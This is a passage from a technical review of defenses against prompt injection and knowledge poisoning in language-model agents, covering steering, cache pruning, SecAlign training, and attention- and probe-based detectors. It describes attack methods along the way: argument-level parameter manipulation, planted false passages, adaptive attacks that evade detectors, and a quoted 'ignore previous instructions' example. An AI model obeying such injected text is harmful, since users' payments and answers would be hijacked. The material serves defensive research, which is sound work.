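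An automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, using feedback from the live agent. It succeeded 67.3% of the time against undefended GPT-OSS-20B and 17.5% of the time against the same model with CounterSteer. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. CounterSteer helped Llama-3.1-8B much less, lowering the rate from 37.7% to 30.7%. Most of the successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B with CounterSteer didn't depend on rewriting, since the original injections already succeeded 14.7% of the time. Russinovich did not test more than six rounds, though an attacker could run more.

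The worst results came from the banking tasks, where attacks still succeeded 45.8% of the time, down from 85.0%. The most successful injected text there was a fake entry on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay, which contained false information but no instructions. Of the attacks in these experiments, this is the closest to a planted answer, and it suggests that steering against instructions gives little protection from false statements. Nobody appears to have tested CounterSteer on knowledge poisoning.

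Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and strength, along with access to the defended model's gradients. The attacker tried to make the agent call a different tool, and only 2 of 52 attacks worked. He also replayed 2,018 attacks that people had written for a public competition, some of them at more than one level, for 2,052 episodes in all. None succeeded with CounterSteer, but only 128 succeeded without it, because the participants had written the attacks for other models.

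During development, a variant of CounterSteer beat the final version on every comparison. On new test data, it did worse than the final version in three comparisons, letting through 16.7% of one kind of attack instead of 4.2%. A defender who tuned the strength of a copy-suppression head on one collection of attacks could likewise choose a setting that works less well on new attacks.

### A readable signal is not always a lever

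Russinovich also tried steering with two other directions that had looked just as promising, but the results were disappointing. The first, which he calls a "prohibition" direction, cleanly separated held-out attacks. Steering along it had almost no effect on attack success, which was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without. The direction apparently encodes the model's decision without influencing it.

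The second direction distinguishes user text from tool text. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering along this direction alone changes attack success, which gives some support to the idea that injections work by making tool output look like user text to the model. The final defense for that model includes some steering along this direction. In Qwen3-30B, steering along it at the same strength has no such effect, although the direction computed from obeyed and ignored orders works well.

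The distinction between detecting an injection and controlling its effect applies to attention heads too. A copy-suppression head that attends strongly to a planted word might help detect the injection even if multiplying the head's output would not protect the model. The reverse is also possible. Only an intervention can establish that changing a component changes the model's behavior, so we learn more about L10H7 from McDougall and colleagues' ablations than we would from its attention pattern.

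Interventions also need good controls. On the data Russinovich used for fitting, random directions of the same size gave attack success rates from 0% to 47.7%, so comparing the fitted direction with only one of them could have made it look either essential or worthless. On a separate set of attacks, the success rate was 2.6% with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a matched random direction. Some of the protection may therefore come from disturbing the injected text in any way.

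### When the attacker changes only an argument

CounterSteer is much weaker against what Russinovich calls parameter manipulation, where the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but fills in a value from the attacker. For example, an agent might call the payment tool as asked but enter the attacker's account number.

The difference already appears with fixed attacks. On held-out web pages, injected instructions to call a different tool worked 98.1% of the time on both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B without a defense, and never in 52 attempts with CounterSteer. With CounterSteer, the success rate of attacks on an argument fell from 96.2% to 13.5% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 100% to 17.3% on Qwen3-30B.

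He then tried 24 wordings of each attack on GPT-OSS-20B. When the attack told the model to call a different tool, at least one wording worked in 3 of 18 samples. When the attack targeted an argument, at least one worked in 13 of 18 samples with CounterSteer and in all 18 without it. The share of individual attempts that worked fell from 70.8% to 30.3%. A stricter count, which requires the attacker's exact text to reach the tool call, gives 1 of 18 with CounterSteer and 3 of 18 without. So in some of the 13 samples, the attack changed the argument, but not to exactly what the attacker wanted.

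Mildly worded attacks were among the most effective. Russinovich fitted the steering direction mainly on orders that claim some authority, and a polite correction to a value doesn't need to claim any. Steering cut the success of authority-claiming attacks by 65% to 79%, but the success of plain attacks by only 34%.

To find out where the model makes the decision, he trained linear probes on its activations to predict whether it would adopt the attacker's value. Probes at the injected text were barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, and probes at the end of the prompt did no better. Probes at the point where the model writes the argument reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.90. The earlier activations may still contain information that linear probes can't find.

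In its written reasoning, the model first quotes the injected sentence and then adopts it. In the median case, it writes the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its reply. CounterSteer edits the tool result, but by then the model can read the sentence from its own text, which the defense never directly edits.

Russinovich steered the model while it was writing, using a direction fitted at the point where it writes the argument and the largest strength that left its other abilities intact. On held-out wordings, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 65 before. Under the search over 24 wordings, attacks still succeeded on 11 of 18 samples, compared with 13 before.

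### Could a brake on copying help here?

Russinovich did not examine copy-suppression heads, so the rest of this reasoning is inference. Quoting a sentence from a tool result is copying, which makes it a more natural target for these heads than an agent's decision to obey. If a defender multiplied the suppression from tool-result positions, as in the previous section's span-limited formula, the model might quote the injected sentence less often and have less of it available when it writes the argument.

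A little evidence suggests that quoting can be reduced. CounterSteer cut the number of replies that quoted the injected order from 7 of 24 to none on attacks that Russinovich designed to pass through the model's own reasoning. The number of replies that adopted the attacker's value fell from 3 of 24 to none, too small a difference to rule out chance. The result comes from steering, so it only shows that an edit to the tool result can affect quoting.

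A more serious difficulty is that models also quote injections to reject them. Undefended GPT-OSS-20B resisted most of the replayed competition attacks, and in 73% of the failures that Russinovich analyzed, the model quoted the attacker's request while declining it. Suppressing copying would affect these quotations too, and might make the model less likely to recognize an attack or tell the user about it, as happened with Shilov and colleagues' gates.

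Suppression would also have to cover the model's own reasoning, since suppressing only untrusted text would not stop the model from copying the value from its reasoning into the tool call. The software could search the reasoning for strings that also occur in a tool result and mark those positions too, but this would also mark an account number taken from a legitimate bill.

If the right value is in the user's request and the attacker's is only in the document, the marks would at least favor the right one. This seems to be the most promising case for copy suppression in agents, but here ordinary software could also check the argument against the request. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with such controls, which trace where an argument came from, although he did not test the combination.

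### Pruning the cache

*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) edits the same positions differently. A model stores the key and value vectors of text it has already processed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. Wang and colleagues call each coordinate of these vectors a neuron, and set a few of these neurons to zero wherever the cache holds retrieved text.

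To choose the neurons, they take eight example prompts and compare two possible replies to each, one that obeys the injected order and one that ignores it. The loss is the difference in probability between the replies' first tokens:

L = p(first token, obeying) − p(first token, ignoring)

A neuron with the value h then gets the score

h · ∂L/∂h

which estimates how much it contributes to obeying. They take each neuron's highest score over all positions, discard neurons that also matter for the proper reply, and prune up to 0.5% of the total.

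With Llama 3 8B, this pruning reduced attack success from 27.9% to 7.4% on questions about single passages and from 69.0% to 15.2% on HotpotQA. With Mistral 7B, attack success on HotpotQA fell from 25.6% to 5.5%. Answer quality without an attack stayed about the same. In Llama, most of the pruned neurons were in the keys, which affect where heads attend, while in Mistral they were more evenly split between keys and values. The refusal study is therefore not enough evidence to assume that every defense of this kind works through values.

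Comparing only the first token works for models that begin their answer right away. Russinovich built his own version of CachePrune and found that on GPT-OSS-20B the loss was exactly zero at the first token, because the model starts reasoning the same way whether or not it later follows the injected instruction. The replies first diverge 4 to 36 tokens in. In a setting like the original one, his version cut attack success from 51% to 1%, but on AgentDojo it only reduced GPT-OSS-20B's compromise rate from 48.3% to 21.6%.

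*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a related method, V-Steer, which edits cached value vectors. It requires no training, but someone must first mark which parts of the prompt should take priority. V-Steer identifies heads that favor the lower-priority text, which brings it closer to the research on copying heads. The paper leaves for later work whether those heads form a stable circuit that causes the behavior.

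### Steering only when a probe fires

CounterSteer and CachePrune treat every retrieved document as suspect. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) steers only when a probe detects an injection. It works with models that take images, video or audio, where an attacker can put an instruction in a picture or a spoken clip.

Lu and colleagues first trained probes to tell whether a model is following the user or the attacker. The probes were close to 100% accurate in most layers, but they could partly have been recognizing the answer, because either the user's or the attacker's answer was appended to the input before the activations were read. Steering provided better evidence, since moving activations along the probe's direction could make the models obey either more or fewer injected instructions.

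They also found several mutually perpendicular directions that separated the two behaviors almost equally well. Some did more damage than others to the model's ordinary answers, so ARGUS searches for the mixture that best preserves them. After the first token of the reply, it also adjusts the strength. If w · a + b is the probe's score for the activation a, with positive scores meaning that the model is following the attacker, the strength is

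α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Subtracting αw lowers the score to −τ, a typical value for replies that follow the user. If the score is already lower, nothing is subtracted. A final probe checks the finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if it still seems to follow the attacker.

Lu and colleagues compared this with a model they had trained to ignore injections, using a method based on SecAlign. All figures are percentages.

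| Input | Attacks obeyed: no defense | ARGUS | Trained model | Accuracy without attack: no defense | ARGUS | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 25.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 40.7 |
| Video | 28.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Audio | 12.6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 60.9 |

ARGUS has no measurable downside here because its detector almost never fired on a harmless input. The test was easy for a detector, since every attack used the same kind of opening and asked the model to print some random strings. None of the attackers adapted to the defense. If the first probe missed a subtler injection, ARGUS would not steer the model at all. CounterSteer avoids this weakness because it is always on. Steering alone was also less reliable than it appears from the table, since 4.3% of the image attacks succeeded without the final check.

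No one has properly compared the two methods. Russinovich tried using ARGUS's rule to set the steering strength in his text-only agents but did not get a valid measurement.

### Training the model instead

SecAlign changes the model's weights. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, take an ordinary instruction with some data, insert a second instruction into the data, and pair the result with two replies. The preferred reply y_w answers the real instruction, and the rejected reply y_l answers the inserted one. Training then minimizes

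−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, and σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, as in the formula for the gates. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. Earlier training methods only rewarded the good reply, which hardly affects the probability of a particular bad one because a language model can produce so many different replies.

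SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested, an automated search using the model's gradients, from 97% to 8% on Llama 3 8B. The model's general usefulness did not fall on a test of single questions and instructions.

SecAlign always inserted the training injections at the end of the data, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that Llama 3.3 70B had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo's agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model replied with nothing. It solved 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. When they put about half of the injections at the beginning instead, the model solved 84.5%, and attack success was 1.9%, down from 14.7% for the original model. Both trained versions learned from the original model's replies. Training on GPT-5's replies gave worse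 results, with 57.7% of tasks solved and 7.7% of attacks successful.

The improved model also scored 67.6% on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples, almost the same as the original's 67.7%. Shilov and colleagues measured only 16.1% for a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B on this kind of test. The difference is unexplained, though the two groups may have used different versions of SecAlign or placed the worked examples differently.

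### The defenses on one model

Russinovich trained his own SecAlign version of GPT-OSS-20B, so three of these defenses can be compared on the same model. The next table adds a simple alternative that marks untrusted text with delimiters in the prompt. The last column gives the number of samples in which at least one of the 24 wordings altered an argument.

| Defense | AgentDojo compromised (%) | Benign utility (% of undefended) | Automated attacker succeeds (%) | Arguments altered (of 18) |
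|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 100 | 67.3 | 18 |
| Delimiters | 42.0 | 92.5 | 58.5 | 18 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 | 88.7 | 30.5 | 17 |
| CounterSteer | 9.1 | 90.6 | 17.5 | 13 |
| SecAlign | see below | 90.4 | 16.0 | 1 |

(The CounterSteer figures come from a repeat run beside the other defenses, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table.)

For SecAlign, the comparable AgentDojo run used a shorter reply-length limit. SecAlign left 9 of 180 cases compromised, compared with 12 for CounterSteer, 32 for CachePrune and 62 with no defense. The difference between SecAlign and CounterSteer could easily be chance. AGRI, a defense that uses a probe to trigger extra reasoning, did slightly better than both against the automated attacker, at 14.3%, but kept only 78% of benign utility.

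The large difference is in the last column. SecAlign's training data included the same families of wording as the search, so 1 of 18 probably overstates how well it would handle new ones. Even so, training evidently had an effect that a fixed vector did not. SecAlign can change how the model reasons after reading the document, which is when the model quotes and adopts the injected instructions. Changing a few copying heads would also act at that stage, but unlike SecAlign, it would have no training signal indicating which quotations lead to harm.

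## Detecting poisoned text from attention and activations

A detector reads a model's attention weights or activations without changing how the model runs, unlike steering, gates and stronger suppression. Other software then deletes the suspicious passage, blocks the reply or warns the user. The model's abilities stay intact, but a false alarm can still deprive the user of a correct answer. Planted answers and planted instructions affect attention differently, so researchers have mostly built separate detectors for them.

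### Passages that attract too much attention

If one planted passage among ten determines the answer, it has to influence the model more than the other nine do. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention as a rough measure of this influence. One of its questions is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer is five, but the planted passage states twice that it is three. When Llama 2 gives the planted answer, single tokens such as "3" in that passage receive more attention than many entire clean passages.

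To score a passage z, they average the attention weights over all layers and heads. The result, A_ij, is the average attention from answer token i to prompt token j. They then add up the answer's attention to the α tokens in the passage that receive the most:

Score(z) = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ Top_α(z)} A_ij

Dividing each score by the total for all retrieved passages turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The experiments used α = 5, α = 10 and a version that counts every token. A small α prevents long passages from scoring highly just because they are long.

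Their attention-variance filter uses these scores to remove outliers:

1. Sort the passages by score, which offsets the model's tendency to attend more to text near the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages and compute the variance of their scores.
3. If the variance is above a threshold, remove the passage with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the variance is low enough or the filter has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.

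The threshold is 26.2, one standard deviation above the average variance for clean passages in one dataset. With ten passages, the variance reaches this threshold when one passage receives about a quarter of the attention and the other nine share the rest equally.

In the main tests, one of the ten passages was planted, and the filter could remove only one passage. The table shows results for PoisonedRAG texts on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, using the version of the filter that counts every token. Each pair gives the percentages without and then with the filter.

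| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 → 64.0 | 50.0 → 56.8 | 23.4 → 8.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0 → 56.0 | 57.4 → 56.8 | 17.2 → 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0 → 67.0 | 21.0 → 57.4 | 29.4 → 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 56.0 → 57.0 | 46.3 → 53.0 | 17.0 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 63.0 | 55.6 → 61.4 | 26.6 → 9.2 |

The filter cuts the attack success rate by 49% to 79%, depending on the model, but four of the five models lose 4 to 8 percentage points of accuracy when there is no attack. GPT-4o is a closed model, so Choudhary and colleagues computed its scores from the attention weights of Mistral 7B. The good result for GPT-4o suggests that a company using a closed model could screen its documents with a small open one.

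The best α depends on the attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack has to guess which α to use. Against CorruptRAG, another method for planting answers, counting every token lowered attack success on Llama 2 only from 63.4% to 38.8%, while setting α = 5 lowered it to 15.4%.

The filter also assumes that planted passages are a minority and that at least two clean passages support the right answer. On clean retrievals it removed a passage 24% of the time, which does little harm when several others contain the same fact. But if only one passage contains the right answer, that passage may attract the most attention and be removed. The first accurate report of a new CEO could easily be such a passage.

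Choudhary and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by optimizing planted passages both to make the model give the false answer and to keep the variance low. The attacker had access to the model, the question and the clean passages. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at best. The researchers used only 20 questions per dataset, chosen mostly because earlier attacks had worked on them without a defense, so the rates are hard to compare with those in the table. Optimizing one passage took about two to five hours on average, depending on the model and dataset. That would deter an attacker who wanted to poison thousands of answers, but not one targeting a single question.

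Choudhary and colleagues also found that poisoned text is hard to hide because the attacker needs the model to copy from it, and the filter largely measures that copying. Removing the words that match the false answer makes the attention more even, but it also makes the model less likely to give that answer.

### Poisoned answers are more confident

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, measure the concentration of attention by its entropy. For each retrieved document D_k with L_k tokens, they add up the attention it receives from all the tokens of the answer and divide by its length:

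Attn(D_k) = (1 / L_k) Σ_t Σ_{j ∈ D_k} a_tj

They divide each document's value by the total to get its share w_k, and compute

H_doc = −Σ_k w_k log w_k

With five documents, the entropy is highest, at about 1.61, when each receives an equal share. In an invented example where two planted documents receive 35% each and three clean ones receive 10% each, it falls to about 1.43. Ren and colleagues found that entropy was lower when the prompt contained planted documents.

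Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that combines this entropy with other measures of how attention spreads over documents and tokens. They tested it on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Each clean prompt contained five documents from Wikipedia, and in each poisoned prompt, PoisonedRAG texts replaced two of the five. The model answered every question ten times, and the classifier used the attention from all ten answers.

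The table gives the AUROC of D-SCAN and some alternatives. RevPRAG is the earlier detector that looks for poisoned answers in activations. In the last two rows, the detector is a language model that was not trained for the task.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| RevPRAG | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
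| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

D-SCAN is the best of these, but much of its lead comes from generating ten answers. With one answer, it is only slightly better than asking Qwen2.5-7B. Asking a model is unreliable, since the larger Qwen model did much worse and Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than guessing.

Ren and colleagues attribute D-SCAN's success mainly to the way attention spreads over documents. The 2Wiki results support this, since removing the document measures lowers the AUROC to 0.81, while removing the token measures lowers it only to 0.86. On HotpotQA, however, removing the token measures lowers the AUROC more, to 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the document measures. The concentration of attention within documents therefore seems to matter as well.

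D-SCAN also detected planted documents when the model did not give the attacker's answer, though less reliably than when it did. This is useful because a defender wants to find a planted document before anyone is misled. Ren and colleagues did not test D-SCAN against an adaptive attacker. The attack that Choudhary and colleagues used to even out attention would probably raise the document entropy too.

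Their most interesting finding is that Llama 3.1 8B was more confident in its answers on 2Wiki when the prompt contained planted documents. The average probability of the tokens in an answer was higher, and the ten answers to a question were more alike. Some detectors look for low confidence, so they would miss these attacks.

The model's confidence may not come from the falsehood. A PoisonedRAG text states an answer to the exact question, whereas a Wikipedia article may contain only one of the facts the model has to combine. An accurate passage written in the same direct style might produce equally confident answers and equally concentrated attention. Ren and colleagues compared planted texts with ordinary retrieved documents, so their experiment can't separate the effect of false information from that of a directly stated answer.

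### Injected orders and the user's instruction

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that some heads attend less to the original instruction when the data contains an injected one. For example, an application might ask a model to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and an attacker might replace the sentence with an order to ignore previous instructions and print "hacked". At the last token before the reply, these heads then shift their attention from the application's instruction to the attacker's.

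Only a few heads do this reliably. To find them, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple order to ignore the instruction. For every head, they measured its total attention to the instruction in both versions. They kept the head if

(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

Here μ is the head's average attention to the instruction and σ is the standard deviation. With k = 4, the gap between the two averages has to be more than four times the sum of the two standard deviations. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B meet this condition. The focus score is the selected heads' average attention to the instruction, and a low score suggests an injection.

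Using only the selected heads instead of all of Llama 3's heads raised the focus score's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.99 on one set of short prompts. Across five models and two datasets, Attention Tracker had an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00. Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work for different datasets and attacks, so a defender would only need to find them once.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this conclusion on agents. They used the formula from Attention Tracker's public code, which divides a head's attention to the instruction I by its attention to the instruction and the data D together:

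FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

With the heads chosen from short generated sentences, the average AUROC over five models was again 0.97 on short prompts, but only 0.57 on AgentDojo. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.83 there, while Qwen2 1.5B scored 0.39, worse than guessing. The tool results in AgentDojo are long and structured, and in Llama 3 the focus scores of clean and attacked cases largely overlapped.

Kawasaki and Lee then replaced the simple average with a weighted sum over all heads, which they call AttnDA. Leaving out a small correction for stability, each head's weight is

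w = (μ_attack − μ_clean) / (v_attack + v_clean)

where μ is the head's average FS and v is its variance. Heads that separate clean from attacked prompts well get large weights. A head can also get a positive weight, which means that it attends more to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads.

The next table shows the average AUROC on AgentDojo after training on different data. The middle column is for a classifier that uses last-layer activations instead of attention.

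| Training data | Attention Tracker | Last-layer activations | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Short prompts (deepset) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject (email) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

AttnDA scored 0.62 when trained on GPT-4's random sentences. So attention contains information about injections in agent tasks, but a detector has to be trained on similar tasks to use it.

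These results come from only 51 AgentDojo cases, covering banking and Slack, which Kawasaki and Lee split between training and testing. They estimate a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the 0.94, but that interval leaves out the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

The informative heads also seem to differ between settings. In Qwen2 1.5B, the weights learned from AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned from the other datasets. When Kawasaki and Lee trained twice on different random samples of AgentDojo, the similarity was 0.80, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the mismatch. About 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, whereas on short prompts and emails, almost all the weight went to heads that attended to it less.

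Researchers identified most copy-suppression heads from simple prompts, either sentences about John and Mary or random sequences of tokens. Those heads may still suppress copied words in an agent's tool results, but anyone who wants to monitor a few of them there would have to measure their attention and activations again on that text.

### Deleting the injected words

When a detector flags a whole document, the user loses any useful information in it. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, try to find the injected words and delete only those. Their defense, Rennervate, records how much attention each retrieved token receives from the first 32 tokens of the reply, in every layer and head. A small trained network identifies which heads and reply tokens matter most and estimates whether each retrieved token belongs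 to an injected instruction.

Single tokens are easy to misjudge, so the software averages the estimates over five neighboring tokens. It reports an injection only if more than five tokens in a row look suspicious. It can then remove the suspicious tokens and let the model answer again from the cleaned text.

Rennervate classified 97.9% to 99.6% of texts correctly on five models, the most recent of which was Llama 3 8B. In the same test, Attention Tracker classified 83.2% correctly on Llama 3. Cleaning the texts reduced the attacks' success rate from between 61% and 86% to at most 0.2%. A judge compared answers from the cleaned texts with answers from the original, unattacked texts. It preferred the answers from the cleaned texts 44% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

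Rennervate needs much more training data than Attention Tracker, about 100,000 texts with every injected token labeled. Its injected instructions were simple questions, such as one asking for the first month of the year, where the attack counted as successful if the reply contained "January". On five combinations of unfamiliar tasks, accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 100%, depending on the model and the combination. Zhong and colleagues report that the defense also withstands adaptive attackers. These tests did not include agents working through long tool results, the setting where Attention Tracker failed.

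Like the learned gates, Rennervate was built to remove instructions, so it would probably not delete the passage about Tim Cook. A defender could train the same network on planted answers, but would need examples in which planted sentences differ from clean ones only in being false.

### Probing hidden states

Attention weights show where heads read from, while a hidden state, the content of the residual stream at some token and layer, contains the combined results of what all the earlier components wrote. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on the hidden state at the point where an agent is about to begin its reply. The probe computes

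z = w · h + b

and a high z means that the latest tool result probably contains an injected order. The training labels record only whether an order was there, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it.

The researchers trained the probes on AgentDojo runs from two environments, with two attacks and two versions of the agent's system instructions. They then tested the probes on runs where the environment, the attack and the system instructions were all new. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same test data to pick the best layer for each model.

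A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.97 on two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. When Qwen3-8B read transcripts from other models' runs, its probe did about as well as probes trained on those models. This is further evidence that a small open model could screen documents for a closed one.

This looks very different from Kawasaki and Lee's result, where a classifier trained on other data scored between 0.54 and 0.59 on AgentDojo. The amount and kind of training data probably explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues used thousands of agent steps, all from AgentDojo, and their tests changed the details of the task but kept the general format. Kawasaki and Lee always used the last layer, which was rarely the best one in Dong and colleagues' models. In Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, the best layer was near the beginning.

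Probes trained on small datasets may also learn shortcuts. When Dong and colleagues trained on fewer examples, the probes soon fit the training data well but did much worse on new settings. With 256 examples, the AUROC on new settings was 0.91, and it kept rising with more data.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found such shortcuts in probes that detect harmful user requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on data like their training data, but on unfamiliar collections of harmful requests their accuracy was never above 44% and sometimes close to zero. When the researchers replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread, the probes still classified most of the questions as harmful. The probes had largely learned typical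 phrasings and alarming words, and a classifier that just counts words did nearly as well on the familiar data.

These tests did not use injected documents, and their numbers aren't directly comparable with an AUROC. A probe's accuracy can drop sharply because its alarm threshold is wrong for the new data, even if the probe still scores attacks higher than harmless inputs. Those higher scores are little help in practice, because a defender has to choose the threshold before the new attack arrives.

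In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary AgentDojo runs, without any attacks, can predict when an agent is about to make a wrong tool call. For three models, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.70 without an attack and about the same under prompt injection. It fell clearly in one condition, system override, where the probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.43. The uncertainty of the tool call's tokens was a better predictor in that condition, with an AUROC of 0.76.

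Uncertainty therefore helped predict agents' mistakes, although Ren and colleagues found that planted answers make a model more confident. The two results concern different things, because Bhandari and Lingthep predicted all wrong tool calls, not only those caused by an attacker. An agent that carries out an injected order might be quite certain about it.

### Using an alarm to change the agent's reasoning

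Dong and colleagues' probes detected injected instructions that the agents went on to obey. Their AUROC was 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B on attacks that an automated attacker had rewritten until they worked. That attacker was optimizing only to fool the agent, so attacks optimized against the probe's score could be harder to detect.

In such cases, the researchers found that the agent often did not mention the risk in its reasoning, or mentioned it and then carried out the order anyway. A readable signal need not control behavior, as Russinovich's "prohibition" direction had already shown. AGRI, the defense that Dong and colleagues built on their probes, uses the signal only as a trigger. If the probe's estimated probability of an injection exceeds 0.5, AGRI begins the model's reasoning on that turn and the next three with a short passage about resisting injected instructions.

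The table shows some results, in percentages, from eight of the hardest combinations of environment, attack and system instructions. Utility is measured on tasks without an attack. In the "always on" version, the software adds the passage at every turn.

| Model | Attack success: none | Always on | AGRI | Utility: none | Always on | AGRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
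| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 66.8 |

The reasoning passage accounts for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks, and the probe leaves harmless tasks mostly undisturbed. AGRI kept about 95% of GPT-OSS-20B's original utility. Russinovich measured only 78% for the same model in his comparison of defenses, and it is unclear why the figures differ.

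A simple reminder after every tool result did almost as well in some models. It cut attack success on Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1% and kept 89.0% utility, without access to the model's internals. But 18.2% of attacks still succeeded on Qwen3-8B and 15.0% on GPT-OSS-20B.

Dong and colleagues also tried to find out what the probes respond to by comparing the probes' scores with the model's answers to 128 descriptions of the situation. For Qwen3-8B, the closest match was a statement that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond. If that is what the probe detects, it would not react to a plain false statement about OpenAI's CEO.

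### What a copy-suppression monitor would record

None of these detectors singles out copy-suppression heads. AttnDA and Rennervate use attention from every head, including any that suppress copying, but they do not record the heads' outputs. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a monitor that does, so its usefulness can only be inferred.

Such a monitor would record two things each time the model is about to write a token: how much attention the head pays to each retrieved token, and how far it lowers the logit of the word it is suppressing. Let t be the token that the earlier layers currently favor most. The amount by which the head lowers t because of what it reads in document D is roughly

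r_i(D) = −Σ_{j ∈ D} a_ij (W_U W_OV x_j)_t

This is the output formula from the first section, restricted to one document and converted to a change in one logit. It omits the rescaling that models apply before computing logits. A large positive r means that the model was about to copy t and that the head lowered the logit of t because t is in D.

Suppose the chatbot is about to name OpenAI's CEO. The head might give 60% of its attention to "Tim" in the planted passage and lower the logit of "Tim" by 0.5. The monitor would record the word, the document and both numbers even if the chatbot answered "Sam", because t is the token the earlier layers favored, not the one the chatbot wrote.

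Because the head responds to accurate text in the same way, the monitor would record the same numbers for a correct report about a new CEO if the model copied the new name equally strongly. Most good answers in a RAG system copy names, dates and figures from the documents, so an alarm triggered whenever the head was active would produce many false alarms. If the model copied correct and planted answers equally strongly, the monitor's AUROC would be 0.5.

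One reason to test the monitor anyway is that L10H7 suppresses confident predictions more. If planted documents make a model unusually confident, r should on average be larger for planted answers than for correct ones. This would also fit the theory that the head's function is to reduce overconfidence.

But then the monitor might only measure confidence, which anyone can estimate with less computation from the probabilities of the output tokens. It would be useful if it added information beyond those probabilities and D-SCAN's attention measures. It could do so because r ties the confidence to a particular word in a particular document. r would be large when the model is confident because it is copying the word, and small when the model is confident because it remembers the answer and the word is absent from the documents.

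A useful experiment would pair each planted passage with an accurate passage of the same length and directness. Without this control, the monitor could score well just by recognizing passages that answer the question outright, as D-SCAN may be doing. Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient because Ren and colleagues measured its confidence and Gupta and colleagues identified its two most likely copy-suppression heads. The experiment should sum both heads' readings, because in GPT-2 Small one negative head does less when the other does more.

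Weak suppression in large models would be less of a problem for this monitor than for a defense that strengthens the heads. A head that lowers a logit by only 0.2 can't easily change an answer, but its output could still help detect copying if the effect is consistent. The monitor would also need little extra memory. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing the attention weights of every head raised memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, while this monitor needs the weights of only one or two heads.

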